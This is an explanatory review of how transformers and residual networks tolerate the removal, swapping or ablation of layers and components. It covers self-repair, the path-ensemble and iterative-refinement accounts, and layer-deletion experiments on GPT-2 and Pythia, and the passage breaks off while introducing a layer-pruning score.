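# Redundancy, self-repair and robustness to layer deletion in transformers

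## What it means to remove a part of a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes it through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. To find out what a part of a trained transformer does, researchers often remove it, run the model again and see what changed.

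When researchers remove part of a transformer, its output often changes less than they expected. If they switch off a part that seemed to supply much of the answer, later parts sometimes change their own output and make up some of the loss, which is called self-repair. Researchers can also remove or swap whole layers in the middle of the stack with a modest loss in performance on some tasks. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass any layer on its way to the output, may explain some of this. These findings matter for interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, because many explanations in the field are claims that a particular layer does a particular job.

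*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Completing it with "8" seems to need two steps, from webs to spider and from spider to eight. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the output, so if the model does go through "spider", we have to look for that step in its internal vectors.

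### The residual stream

For each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, a list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Every layer then adds to it twice, once from each of its two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, and each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and brings in a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The MLP sublayer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately, through a large number of simple units, the neurons. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer $l$ as follows:

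$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream on entering the layer, $a_l$ the attention output and $m_l$ the MLP output. (Some models, such as those of the Pythia family, compute both sublayers from $h_l$ at once.) The plus signs are the residual connections. No sublayer replaces the stream, so after $L$ layers it is simply a sum:

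$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

A component is anything that contributes a term to this sum: a head, a neuron, a sublayer or a whole layer. Removing one term can change later terms, because each term depends on the ones before it. For example, removing the attention output of layer 5 changes the input to layer 20 and may change its output. This dependence causes most of the difficulty in interpreting ablation experiments.

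Norm stands for normalization, which brings the vector to a standard size before a sublayer uses it. In the common version, RMSNorm, the model divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the mean first. At the end, the model normalizes $h_L$ once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable.

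Researchers can also apply this last step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a rough estimate of which tokens the stream makes most likely at that depth.

### Ways of removing a component

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a run with something that lacks the information of interest. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on some other input. Layer deletion skips a whole layer by setting $h_{l+1} = h_l$, which is equivalent to zero-ablating both its sublayers at once.

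These methods don't remove the same amount. For a given neuron, zero may lie far outside the values that normally occur, so *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, classes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. A large effect may then come as much from giving later layers unusual input as from removing information. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats every ablation as a dose along a line between a component's value on one input and its value on a contrasting input. If a neuron takes the value 3 on a true statement and −1 on its false counterpart, setting it to zero moves it three quarters of the way to the opposite value in the first case and one quarter of the way in the second. The same operation therefore removes three times as much signal from the true statement as from the false one.

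Activation patching chooses the replacement value more deliberately. The researcher runs the model on two matched prompts, such as the spider prompt and "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is", and copies an internal value from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Copying from the honey run into the spider run (noising) tests whether the original value was necessary for the model to answer "8". Copying from the spider run into the honey run (denoising) tests whether the value is sufficient to make the model answer "8". The results can differ, since a value may be sufficient without being necessary if the model has another way to reach the answer.

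### Measuring what changed

The simplest measure of an intervention's effect is the change in the correct token's logit. Many experiments instead use the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus the logit of a chosen incorrect token such as "6". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, partly because it also detects components that make the correct answer less likely.

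KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens. With $P$ for the intact model's probabilities and $Q$ for the altered model's,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the intact and ablated models give the same distribution, and it grows as the two distributions differ more. If the intact model gives "8" a probability of 0.9 and "6" the remaining 0.1, and an ablation changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). Accuracy on the question doesn't change, because "8" is still the most probable answer.

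Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a stretch of real text. It is the exponential of the average over tokens of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to guessing evenly among ten tokens every time. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, it can hide a serious loss in a rare skill. If one token in a thousand depends on a certain fact, and an ablation cuts the model's probability for that token by a factor of a hundred, perplexity rises by less than half a percent. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites a practical example from earlier work by Jaiswal and colleagues, in which perplexity did not reveal failures on knowledge-intensive tasks after model compression.

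### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component can influence the answer in two ways. Its output is added to the final sum, where it directly raises or lowers the correct token's logit, and later components may also use that output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) separate the two in *The Hydra Effect*, using definitions from the study of causal models. The direct effect of altering a component is the change in the model's output when every other component keeps its value from the intact run. The total effect is the change when all later components can change in response. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

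The direct effect can be computed without a second run. If the final normalization factor is fixed at its value in the intact run, the step from $h_L$ to the logits is linear, and the correct token's logit is a sum of one term per component (plus a constant in some models). The term for component $i$ is $w \cdot C_i$, where $C_i$ is the component's output and $w$ combines the normalization with the correct token's part of the unembedding. Researchers also call this term the component's direct effect, because removing only this term would lower the logit by that amount.

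One would expect the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect. The ablated component's own term is gone, and later components that relied on it may now fail as well. McGrath and colleagues found the opposite in most layers of the model that they studied. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap into a definition:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

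Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit when the component is absent, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the component's direct effect. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablating it with a value from an unrelated text brings its direct effect near zero, so $\Delta\text{DE} \approx -0.5$. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, which means that changes later in the network have made up for three fifths of the loss. The correct token's odds relative to a token whose logit is unchanged then fall by a factor of about 1.2, instead of 1.65 without self-repair.

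The self-repair value can also be negative. If the logit had fallen by 0.7, the formula would give −0.2, which Rushing and Nanda prefer to call downstream breakage because later components did worse without the head. If the logit had risen by 0.1 after the ablation, self-repair would be 0.6, more than the 0.5 the head contributed.

Self-repair in this sense is a net sum over everything downstream, including the final normalization, so it doesn't identify what compensated. The literature has several terms for that. McGrath and colleagues call it the Hydra effect when a later attention sublayer contributes more after an earlier one is removed. A backup head is an attention head that matters little in the intact model but a lot once another head is removed. Ahmad and colleagues describe counterweights, later components that always oppose an earlier component's signal, so that removing the signal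 also removes the opposition.

A toy model from McGrath and colleagues shows why it is hard to tell from ablation alone whether a later component cancels an earlier one or backs it up. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is a component whose normal value is $u$, and $f$ is what a later component adds. Ablation sets $x$ to zero. If the later component always adds $f = -x$, it cancels the signal, and $y$ is 0 with or without the ablation. If it adds nothing when $x = u$ and adds $u$ otherwise, it works as a backup, and $y$ is $u$ with or without the ablation. In both cases, the ablation has a direct effect of $-u$ and a total effect of zero, even though $x$ normally supplies the whole output in the backup case and has no net influence on it in the cancellation case.

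The formula can miss the repair of an intermediate step. In the spider example, the part of the network that produces "spider" may add nothing directly to the logit of "8" and only supply an input to a later step. Suppose we ablate that part and another layer derives "spider" afresh, so that the answer survives. The direct effect was zero and the logit didn't change, so the formula returns zero self-repair despite the repair. McGrath and colleagues list as an open question whether there is a Hydra effect for internal features as well as for logits.

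### Why an ablation may do little

Suppose a researcher ablates one head at layer 20 while the model completes the spider prompt, and the model still predicts "8" about as strongly as before. The simplest explanation is that the head contributed little to the logit of "8", either directly or through later components that used its output.

Ablating a component may also have no effect because another component carries the same information. Two heads might both bring "spider" to the final position, where an MLP sublayer turns it into "8". If that sublayer responds to one copy as strongly as to two, ablating either head alone changes nothing, while ablating both would destroy the answer. No other component changes its behavior to compensate for the missing head. This kind of redundancy hides only contributions that pass through a later step. If two heads each add directly to the logit of "8",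 it can't hide the ablation of either one, because the final sum loses a term.

Later components may also react to the ablation. When the head's direct contribution disappears, a backup head may contribute more, or a component that opposed the head may do so less. The final normalization can have a similar effect even if no component reacts. If the ablation shortens the residual stream vector, the normalization divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the remaining contributions. To detect such reactions, a researcher has to compare the direct effects of all later components in the runs with and without the ablation. Gupta and colleagues start with the direct contribution that the ablation removed and subtract the amount that each type of response restores, which leaves the harm at the output.

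Finally, the test may not measure what was lost. Accuracy stays the same if the right answer's lead shrinks but it still ranks first. Perplexity barely changes if the model loses a skill that few tokens depend on. The logit difference between "8" and "6" doesn't change when both logits fall equally. The choice of prompts can also hide a loss, since a head that the model needs for insects but not for spiders will seem unused on the spider prompt.

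More than one of these can be true of the same component at once. Only the first means that the ablated part is unimportant, and the size of the change at the output isn't enough to distinguish it from the others.

### The step from webs to "spider"

There is decent evidence that the model represents an intermediate "spider" and uses it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's residual stream for each of many words. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction at every token position changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 such two-step prompts, the swap made the matching new answer the top answer in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

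The literature calls the unspoken middle item the bridge entity. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They found substantial evidence for the first step and only moderate evidence for the second, with large differences between types of question. A model may also reach the answer by more than one route. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas and found both a route through "Texas" and a shortcut. Replacing Texas with California inside the model changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, so the longer route did affect the answer.

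It is harder to establish where the step happens. Within a single pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so, as Csordás and colleagues point out, a step that uses an earlier result should happen in a later layer. This gives the order of the steps but not the specific layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) does identify a layer. It applies the logit lens to a trained model, finds strong evidence of the bridge entity by layer 5 and treats that layer as the transition between the two steps. Yang and colleagues, however, expected the real pathway to be more spread out over layers and tokens than their own test assumed. With chains of three or four facts, even the order becomes doubtful. In *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues could often decode the final answer at an earlier layer than a bridge entity, though not on two-step questions.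 *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that models do reason in their hidden states, but grants that the evidence for hidden steps doesn't establish "a single privileged layer".

Suppose we want to test whether the step from webs to "spider" happens at layer 20. If "spider" is readable there, an earlier layer may have put it there. If a swap at layer 20 changes the answer, later layers use what passes through that point, but it may have come from an earlier layer. Deleting layer 20 seems more direct, but if the model still answers "8", the step may have happened elsewhere, or it may have happened at layer 20 in the intact model, with a later layer repeating it after the deletion.

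## Theory: what residual connections predict about deleting and reordering layers

A theory of how much harm deleting a layer should do predates large language models. It comes from image recognition, where researchers used residual connections to train networks with a hundred or more layers.

### Unrolling the network into paths

Call anything that adds its output to its own input a block. A transformer layer is a block, and so is each of its sublayers. In an image network a block typically holds two or three convolution layers, which filter the image. If block $i$ adds $f_i$ of its input, three blocks in a row give

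$$h_3 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2\big(h_0 + f_1(h_0)\big) + f_3\Big(h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2\big(h_0 + f_1(h_0)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose for now that every block is linear, so that $f_i$ just multiplies its input by a matrix $F_i$. Then we can multiply everything out:

$$h_3 = (I + F_3)(I + F_2)(I + F_1)\,h_0 = \big(I + F_1 + F_2 + F_3 + F_2F_1 + F_3F_1 + F_3F_2 + F_3F_2F_1\big)\,h_0$$

Each of the eight terms is a path from input to output. The term $F_3F_1$, for example, passes through blocks 1 and 3 and skips block 2. Deleting block 2 sets $F_2$ to zero, which removes every term that contains $F_2$ and leaves four: $I$, $F_1$, $F_3$ and $F_3F_1$. A network without residual connections has only the term $F_3F_2F_1$, so deleting any block breaks its only path.

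With $n$ blocks there are $2^n$ paths, because a path either passes through a block or bypasses it. The number of paths of length $x$ is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{x}$, so most paths have a length near $n/2$. Deleting one block halves the number of paths, and the long ones suffer most, since a long path is more likely to contain the deleted block. After $d$ deletions the share of length-$x$ paths that survive is

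$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}$$

In a network of 54 blocks, one deletion spares 81% of the paths of length 10 but only 26% of those of length 40.

The number of remaining paths doesn't by itself measure the damage from deleting a layer. If we treat a transformer layer as one block, deleting it leaves half of the paths. If we treat its two sublayers as separate blocks, the same deletion leaves a quarter, but the model's output is the same either way. To predict the damage, we also need a claim about how much different paths contribute.

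### Tests on image networks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed this unrolling and argued that the paths work like an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are averaged, so no single path matters much. They trained a residual network with 54 blocks (110 layers, as image researchers count) on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, then deleted one block at a time. Deleting most blocks made no noticeable difference to the error rate, and deleting one of the few that also reduce the image's resolution had a modest effect. They also trained a 15-layer network of the older VGG design, which has no skip connections, and found that deleting any one layer reduced its performance to chance. A larger residual network trained on ImageNet behaved much like the one trained on CIFAR-10.

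Error also rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks. Deleting ten of the 54 leaves about a thousandth of the paths (the paper's figure of $10^{-6}$ is a slip, since $2^{-10}$ is about $10^{-3}$). The error was then around 20%. Veit and colleagues call this a slight drop in performance, which seems generous given the intact model's error of about 6%, though 20% is still far below the 90% that guessing would give. After twenty deletions, performance dropped severely.

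In another experiment they swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, excluding blocks that change the resolution. Swapping removes some paths and creates others that never occurred in training, in which late transformations come before early ones. Error again rose smoothly with the amount of reordering.

Veit and colleagues also asked which path lengths matter for learning. Training changes the weights by following the gradient, which is computed backwards from the output. They sent the gradient back through a trained network along single randomly chosen paths and measured how much of it reached the input. The amount fell roughly exponentially with path length. When they multiplied it by the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. As a check, they retrained the network using only 23 random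 blocks at each training step, so that the average path had 11.5 blocks. The retrained network had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full model, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that training doesn't need the long paths. It is weaker evidence about what a trained network computes, because the experiment measured the learning signal, and the forward pass still ran through every block. The explanation of multiple deletions is also a bit strained. Veit and colleagues say that many paths of 5 to 17 blocks survive ten deletions, but by their own formula 34% survive at length 5, 8% at length 11 and 1.5% at length 17. If the surviving paths explain why the network still classifies about 80% of the images correctly, they must be highly redundant.

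In their main experiments, Veit and colleagues found this tolerance in networks trained without stochastic depth, a method that prepares a network for missing parts by dropping random blocks during training. When they tried stochastic depth, resilience to deletion improved only slightly.

Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested the ensemble idea by building wide networks instead of deep ones. Each of their blocks adds up $k$ functions of the same input. A 14-layer network with $k = 10$ had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, while two versions of the 110-layer residual network with about as many parameters had 6.37% and 6.61%. Width could therefore replace much of the depth, which fits the idea that long paths matter little. The result doesn't show that accuracy depends on the number of paths. Abdi and Nahavandi count $2^{kn}$ paths for $n$ blocks, or about $2^{60}$ for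 the six blocks here, but functions within one block don't feed into each other, so multiplying out as above gives only $1 + k$ choices per block. By that count, the 14-layer network has about 1.8 million additive paths and the 110-layer network has $2^{54}$, yet their errors are similar.

Abdi and Nahavandi also found a limit to how much depth they could remove. An 8-layer network with $k = 4$ had an error of 9.28%, while a plain 24-layer network of the same size had 7.75%. They conclude that width can replace depth only above some minimum depth, which suggests that some of the network's computation has to happen in sequence.

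### Where the path picture fails

Real blocks aren't linear, and for a nonlinear block $f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))$ need not equal $f_2(h_0) + f_2(f_1(h_0))$. Suppose $f_2$ is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and let $h_0 = 1$ and $f_1(h_0) = -2$. Block 2 receives −1 and adds 0, whereas two separate paths would have added $f_2(1) + f_2(-2) = 1$. Because a later block acts on the sum of everything before it, we can't divide its output among the paths that lead into it. Deleting block 1 in this example also changes what block 2 contributes, since block 2 now receives 1 and adds 1. Normalization in transformers is another nonlinearity of this kind.

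Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, work out what the expansion looks like for nonlinear blocks. They multiply each block's output by a factor $\lambda$ and expand in powers of it:

$$h_n = h_0 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h_0) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} f_j'(h_0)\, f_i(h_0) + O(\lambda^3)$$

Here $f_j'(h_0)$ is the Jacobian of block $j$, the matrix that describes how the block's output responds to small changes in its input around $h_0$. The two-block term is therefore a linear approximation of block $j$ applied to the output of block $i$, which isn't the same as $f_j(f_i(h_0))$. Higher terms involve higher derivatives, and Dherin and Munn find them much harder to interpret. They present the formula as a proof of the ensemble view. The formula also shows the limits of that view, because a few low-order terms describe the network well only if $\lambda$ is small, and standard networks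 use $\lambda = 1$.

The word "ensemble" is also misleading because the paths share weights. An ordinary ensemble works because its members' mistakes partly cancel, which requires the members to be at least somewhat independent. The $2^{54}$ paths in the network of Veit and colleagues are all drawn from the same 54 blocks, so a mistake in any one block affects half of the paths. Dherin and Munn call the analogy inexact for this reason.

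*Do ResNets Route?* (2026) moves away from additive paths and examines whether the blocks' corrections and their interactions form sparse units that are active only for certain inputs. If so, deleting a block would do no harm on most inputs but serious harm on a few, and an average error rate would reflect little of that harm.

### Path lengths shift during training

Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, derived a formula for how much paths of each length weigh in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In a network of depth $p$, paths of length $r$ get a weight proportional to

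$$\binom{p-1}{r-1}\,\beta^{\,r}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the possible choices of layers for such a path. The factor $\beta$, which grows with the scale of the weights, is multiplied in once for each layer on the path. For deep networks, the product peaks sharply at a length of $\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\,p$. With 100 layers, the peak is near length 9 for $\beta = 0.1$, 33 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 67 for $\beta = 2$.

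With a common way of setting the initial weights, $\beta$ starts below 1, so paths shorter than half the depth dominate. Littwin and Wolf argue that training then increases the scale, which makes the effective ensemble deeper. In a small 10-layer network, they found that the relevant scaling parameters grew during training. The formula relies on simplifications borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, such as treating each path as active or inactive at random. They acknowledge that their modelling assumptions don't hold in real networks, so the direction of the shift is more believable than any particular number.

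If they are right, a network should become less tolerant of deletion as training goes on. One deletion leaves a share $(n-x)/n$ of the paths of length $x$ intact. If the dominant length grows from a third of the depth to two thirds, that share falls from two thirds to one third. The shift may not go that far in practice, because Veit and colleagues found that short paths still dominated the gradient in a trained network.

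### Why a swap should cost less than a deletion

The same algebra predicts that exchanging two neighbouring blocks does less damage than deleting one of them, provided that each block changes the stream only a little. Write the two blocks as $I + eA$ followed by $I + eB$, where $A$ and $B$ are matrices of ordinary size and $e$ is a small number. The intact pair computes

$$(I + eB)(I + eA) = I + e(A + B) + e^2BA$$

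Deleting block A leaves $I + eB$, so the error is $eA + e^2BA$, which is of order $e$. Swapping the blocks gives

$$(I + eA)(I + eB) = I + e(A + B) + e^2AB$$

Both blocks still make their main contribution, so the terms of order $e$ cancel when we compare the swapped version with the original, leaving a difference of $e^2(BA - AB)$. With $e = 0.1$, the deletion error is around 0.1 and the swap error around 0.01. If $BA = AB$, the swap causes no error, but the deletion error is unchanged.

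To see what the small error contains, let the stream have three coordinates, for "webs", "spider" and "eight". Block A turns webs into spider and block B turns spider into eight. Starting from $(1, 0, 0)$ with $e = 0.1$:

| | webs | spider | eight | size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| block A deleted | 1 | 0 | 0 | about 0.1 |
| blocks swapped | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

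The swap changes the stream a tenth as much as the deletion does, but it destroys the answer just as completely. "Spider" is still written to the stream, but only after the one block that could have used it has run. A two-step chain depends on the term $e^2BA$, which the swap changes. So if swapping two blocks has little effect on average, most of the output doesn't depend on their order, but a particular two-step answer still might.

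For larger reorderings, the error is, up to terms of order $e^3$, a sum of differences like $e^2(BA - AB)$, one for each pair of blocks whose order has changed. Exchanging two blocks that lie $d$ places apart reverses $2d - 1$ pairs. At a distance of five, the errors from the nine reversed pairs would add up to 0.09 if they all pointed the same way, which is nearly the error from deleting a block. Veit and colleagues measured reordering by Kendall's tau, which counts these reversed pairs. Small updates would therefore produce the smooth rise in error they found even if the paths didn't work as an ensemble.

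The updates in transformers are probably not small enough. Here $e$ corresponds to the spectral norm of a layer's Jacobian, the largest factor by which the layer's update can stretch a small change in its input. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) measured this norm in two small language models. In GPT-2 Medium, the average was between 1.06 and 1.47 for layers 4 to 11 and fell to 0.75 at layer 20, the only layer where the norm stayed below 1 on all test prompts. In Pythia-410M, it rose from 1.05 at layer 12 to 12.3 at the last layer. The spectral norm describes the worst direction, so a typical change may grow much less, but no layer's norm was close to 0.1. At $e = 1$, swapping loses most of its advantage over deletion. In the example above, the swap error would be 1 and the deletion error about 1.4.

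Swapping two layers can also do little damage if they compute nearly the same function. The nonlinear version of $BA - AB$, which Garcia also derives, applies each layer's Jacobian to the other layer's update and takes the difference. When the two functions are nearly the same, this difference is close to zero however large the updates are. So if swapping two layers of a transformer does little damage, the layers may be making small changes, working on unrelated things, or doing nearly the same thing.

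### Iterative refinement

*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) offers the main alternative to the ensemble reading. If a residual network averages over many subnetworks, each block has to work with a different kind of input in each of them, and it isn't clear how it could. The paper suggests that the input hardly changes in kind. Within a stage, which is a run of blocks between two changes of resolution, the first block makes a rough estimate of a set of features and the following blocks refine it. Deleting a block then passes a slightly worse estimate to the next one, which can still refine it. On this account, blocks within a stage are also roughly interchangeable, though the paper allows that a network could come to depend on a particular order.

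They make this precise by requiring that the estimate be right on average at every block. If $a^k$ is the value of a feature after block $k$ and $A$ the value towards which it converges, then

$$\mathbb{E}[a^k - A] = 0$$

and it follows that each block's update must average to zero over the data. They checked the condition on 5,000 images in a 50-layer residual network. In three of its four stages the mean error was close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the last stage the early estimates were too low. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks. If one takes $A$ from the stage's own final output, almost any sum of updates will get closer to it as fewer updates remain.

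Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, give a reason why training should produce refinement. When updates are small, the final loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} f_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j}$$

where, in their numbering, block $j$ takes $h_j$ as its input. Training lowers the left side, and one way to do so is to make each update point against the gradient of the loss, so that every block takes a small step towards a better prediction. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between update and gradient in several image networks and found it negative for all blocks, more so for the later ones. For the last block of the 110-layer network it was around −0.1. In a space of 4,096 dimensions that is well beyond chance, but it also means that only about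 1% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The remaining 99% may be doing something other than stepping straight downhill, or may be irrelevant to the output.

Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks build the representation and later ones refine it. One of their networks has ten blocks of constant width and resolution, which makes it the most like a transformer, whose residual stream also has a constant width. In that network, the first blocks made updates up to twice as long as the vector they received, and deleting the first block was catastrophic. Most later blocks made small changes, and deleting one of them had little effect.

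### Telling the two readings apart

Many well-known results fit both the paths reading and the refinement reading. Both lead us to expect that a residual network survives the loss of a single block, that it gets worse gradually as more blocks are removed, and that moderate reordering does moderate harm. Both also explain why VGG fails when a layer is deleted, since it has neither bypassing paths nor a running estimate for the next layer to improve. Showing that a transformer tolerates the deletion of a middle layer therefore doesn't support one reading over the other.

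The position of the deleted block is more informative. Every block lies on half of the paths, so path counting alone gives no reason why the first block should matter more than the tenth. Refinement does give a reason, because some block has to produce the estimate that the others improve. Deleting the first block is catastrophic, which fits refinement better, although the path reading could also explain it if paths through that block contribute more to the output.

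Another test is to run a block several times. If the block improves an estimate, the extra passes should help or at least do no harm. The path reading gives no reason to expect an improvement, because repetition creates paths that never occurred in training. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of their 110-layer network for 20 additional steps. Without rescaling, the activations exploded. With rescaling, accuracy on the most borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such images, and the loss on the whole test set got worse. When they forced most blocks in each stage to share one set of weights, the network did worse than an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters. Giving each repetition its own normalization made it slightly better than the 38-layer network. The blocks in a stage seem to do similar work without being copies of one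 another.

The ensemble and refinement views differ most in what they predict the surviving blocks will do after a deletion. Removing one member of an ensemble doesn't change what the others contribute, but removing a block that refines an estimate leaves later blocks with a worse estimate and more to correct. Suppose the right value is 8, the stream starts at 0, and each of three blocks closes half of the remaining gap. The blocks add 4, 2 and 1, and the result is 7. If we delete the block that added 4, the other two add 4 and 2, and the result is 6. The deleted block had contributed 4, but the output falls by only 1, so self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's sense is 3.

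These blocks are linear apart from a constant, so the path expansion also describes them exactly. In this expansion, the longer paths through the deleted block had been subtracting part of what the block added directly, and deleting the block removes those paths too. The path expansion is therefore compatible with refinement, which conflicts only with the stronger claim that the paths contribute independently. Comparing the later components' direct effects with and without the deletion would test that claim.

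## Experiments that delete whole layers

### The first deletions in language models

The deletion test moved from image networks to language models in 2023. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) mainly set out to improve the logit lens. Their tuned lens applies a separate learned linear map to the residual stream at each layer before the unembedding turns it into logits. In an appendix, they also deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured the loss on the Pile, the large text collection the model was trained on. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer raised perplexity by an amount they call "nearly imperceptible". However, they judged this from a chart whose scale also had to fit the increase from deleting the first layer, so it could hide smaller increases that still matter.

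They also measured the cosine between each layer's update and the gradient of the loss, as Jastrzębski and colleagues had done for image networks. At every layer of Pythia 6.9B, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, as the refinement reading predicts. But its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, so at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along the gradient, compared with about 1% for the last block of the image network.

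Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, 12 to 48 layers) and four Pythia models (410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, 24 or 32 layers) on one million tokens of the Pile, deleting each layer in turn and swapping each pair of adjacent layers. Their main measure was the share of positions at which the altered model's most probable next token matched the intact model's, which they report as 72–95%. This range evidently leaves out the first layer, where both deletion and swapping were catastrophic.

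Removing one middle layer changes from 5% to more than 25% of the model's top predictions. A changed prediction isn't always a mistake, since "large" may work as well as "big". Still, the predictions change much more than the perplexity result suggests.

Without its first layer, a model spread its probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one. Lad and colleagues infer that this layer is an extension of the embedding. The argument is strongest for Pythia, where attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP sublayer has access only to the current token. If they are right, deleting the first layer does so much damage because every later layer then receives an unfamiliar kind of input, and the size of the damage is weak evidence about any particular computation. Swapping the last layer with its neighbour was catastrophic in Pythia, while GPT-2 models largely kept their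 predictions.

GPT-2 was also more robust overall. Lad and colleagues suggest this is because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and because each of its layers holds fewer parameters. For example, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B are nearly the same size, but GPT-2 XL has twice as many layers, so deleting one removes about half as much of the model. This makes it hard to compare the robustness of models with different depths.

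Swapping two adjacent middle layers did less harm than deleting one, as expected if each layer makes only a small update. Lad and colleagues read this as evidence that some of the layers' operations commute, but say the interpretation needs further experiments. Swapping would also do less harm than deleting if adjacent layers did nearly the same thing.

### Four proposed stages

From these results and some further measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that a language model works in four stages:

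| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | join neighbouring tokens into words and names | early heads attend mostly to the previous five tokens; the first layer is indispensable |
| Feature engineering | build up features of the context | other studies find that probes and patching work best here; the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | turn features into candidate next tokens | neurons that promote particular tokens appear; logit-lens predictions approach the final one |
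| Residual sharpening | remove candidates that add noise | neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The deletion data alone distinguish a fragile beginning and, in some models, a fragile end from a tolerant middle, but they don't show a boundary between the second and third stages. The evidence for that boundary comes largely from the logit lens, which is unreliable at intermediate layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens throughout the Pythia models, so some of the apparent lack of progress in early layers comes from reading them in the wrong format. The "ensembling" in the third stage is an inference from the robustness itself, which the refinement interpretation explains equally well.

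Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy, allow several stages to overlap, and expect particular kinds of token to be processed differently. The revised version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), keeps the range of 72–95% and still presents the stages as a hypothesis.

### Choosing layers to remove for good

If a model can spare some of its layers, removing them permanently makes it smaller and faster. Engineers call this pruning, and it needs a way of choosing the layers. Men and colleagues, in *ShortGPT* (2024), introduced a score called Block Influence. Apart from a step that clips negative cosines, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, write it as

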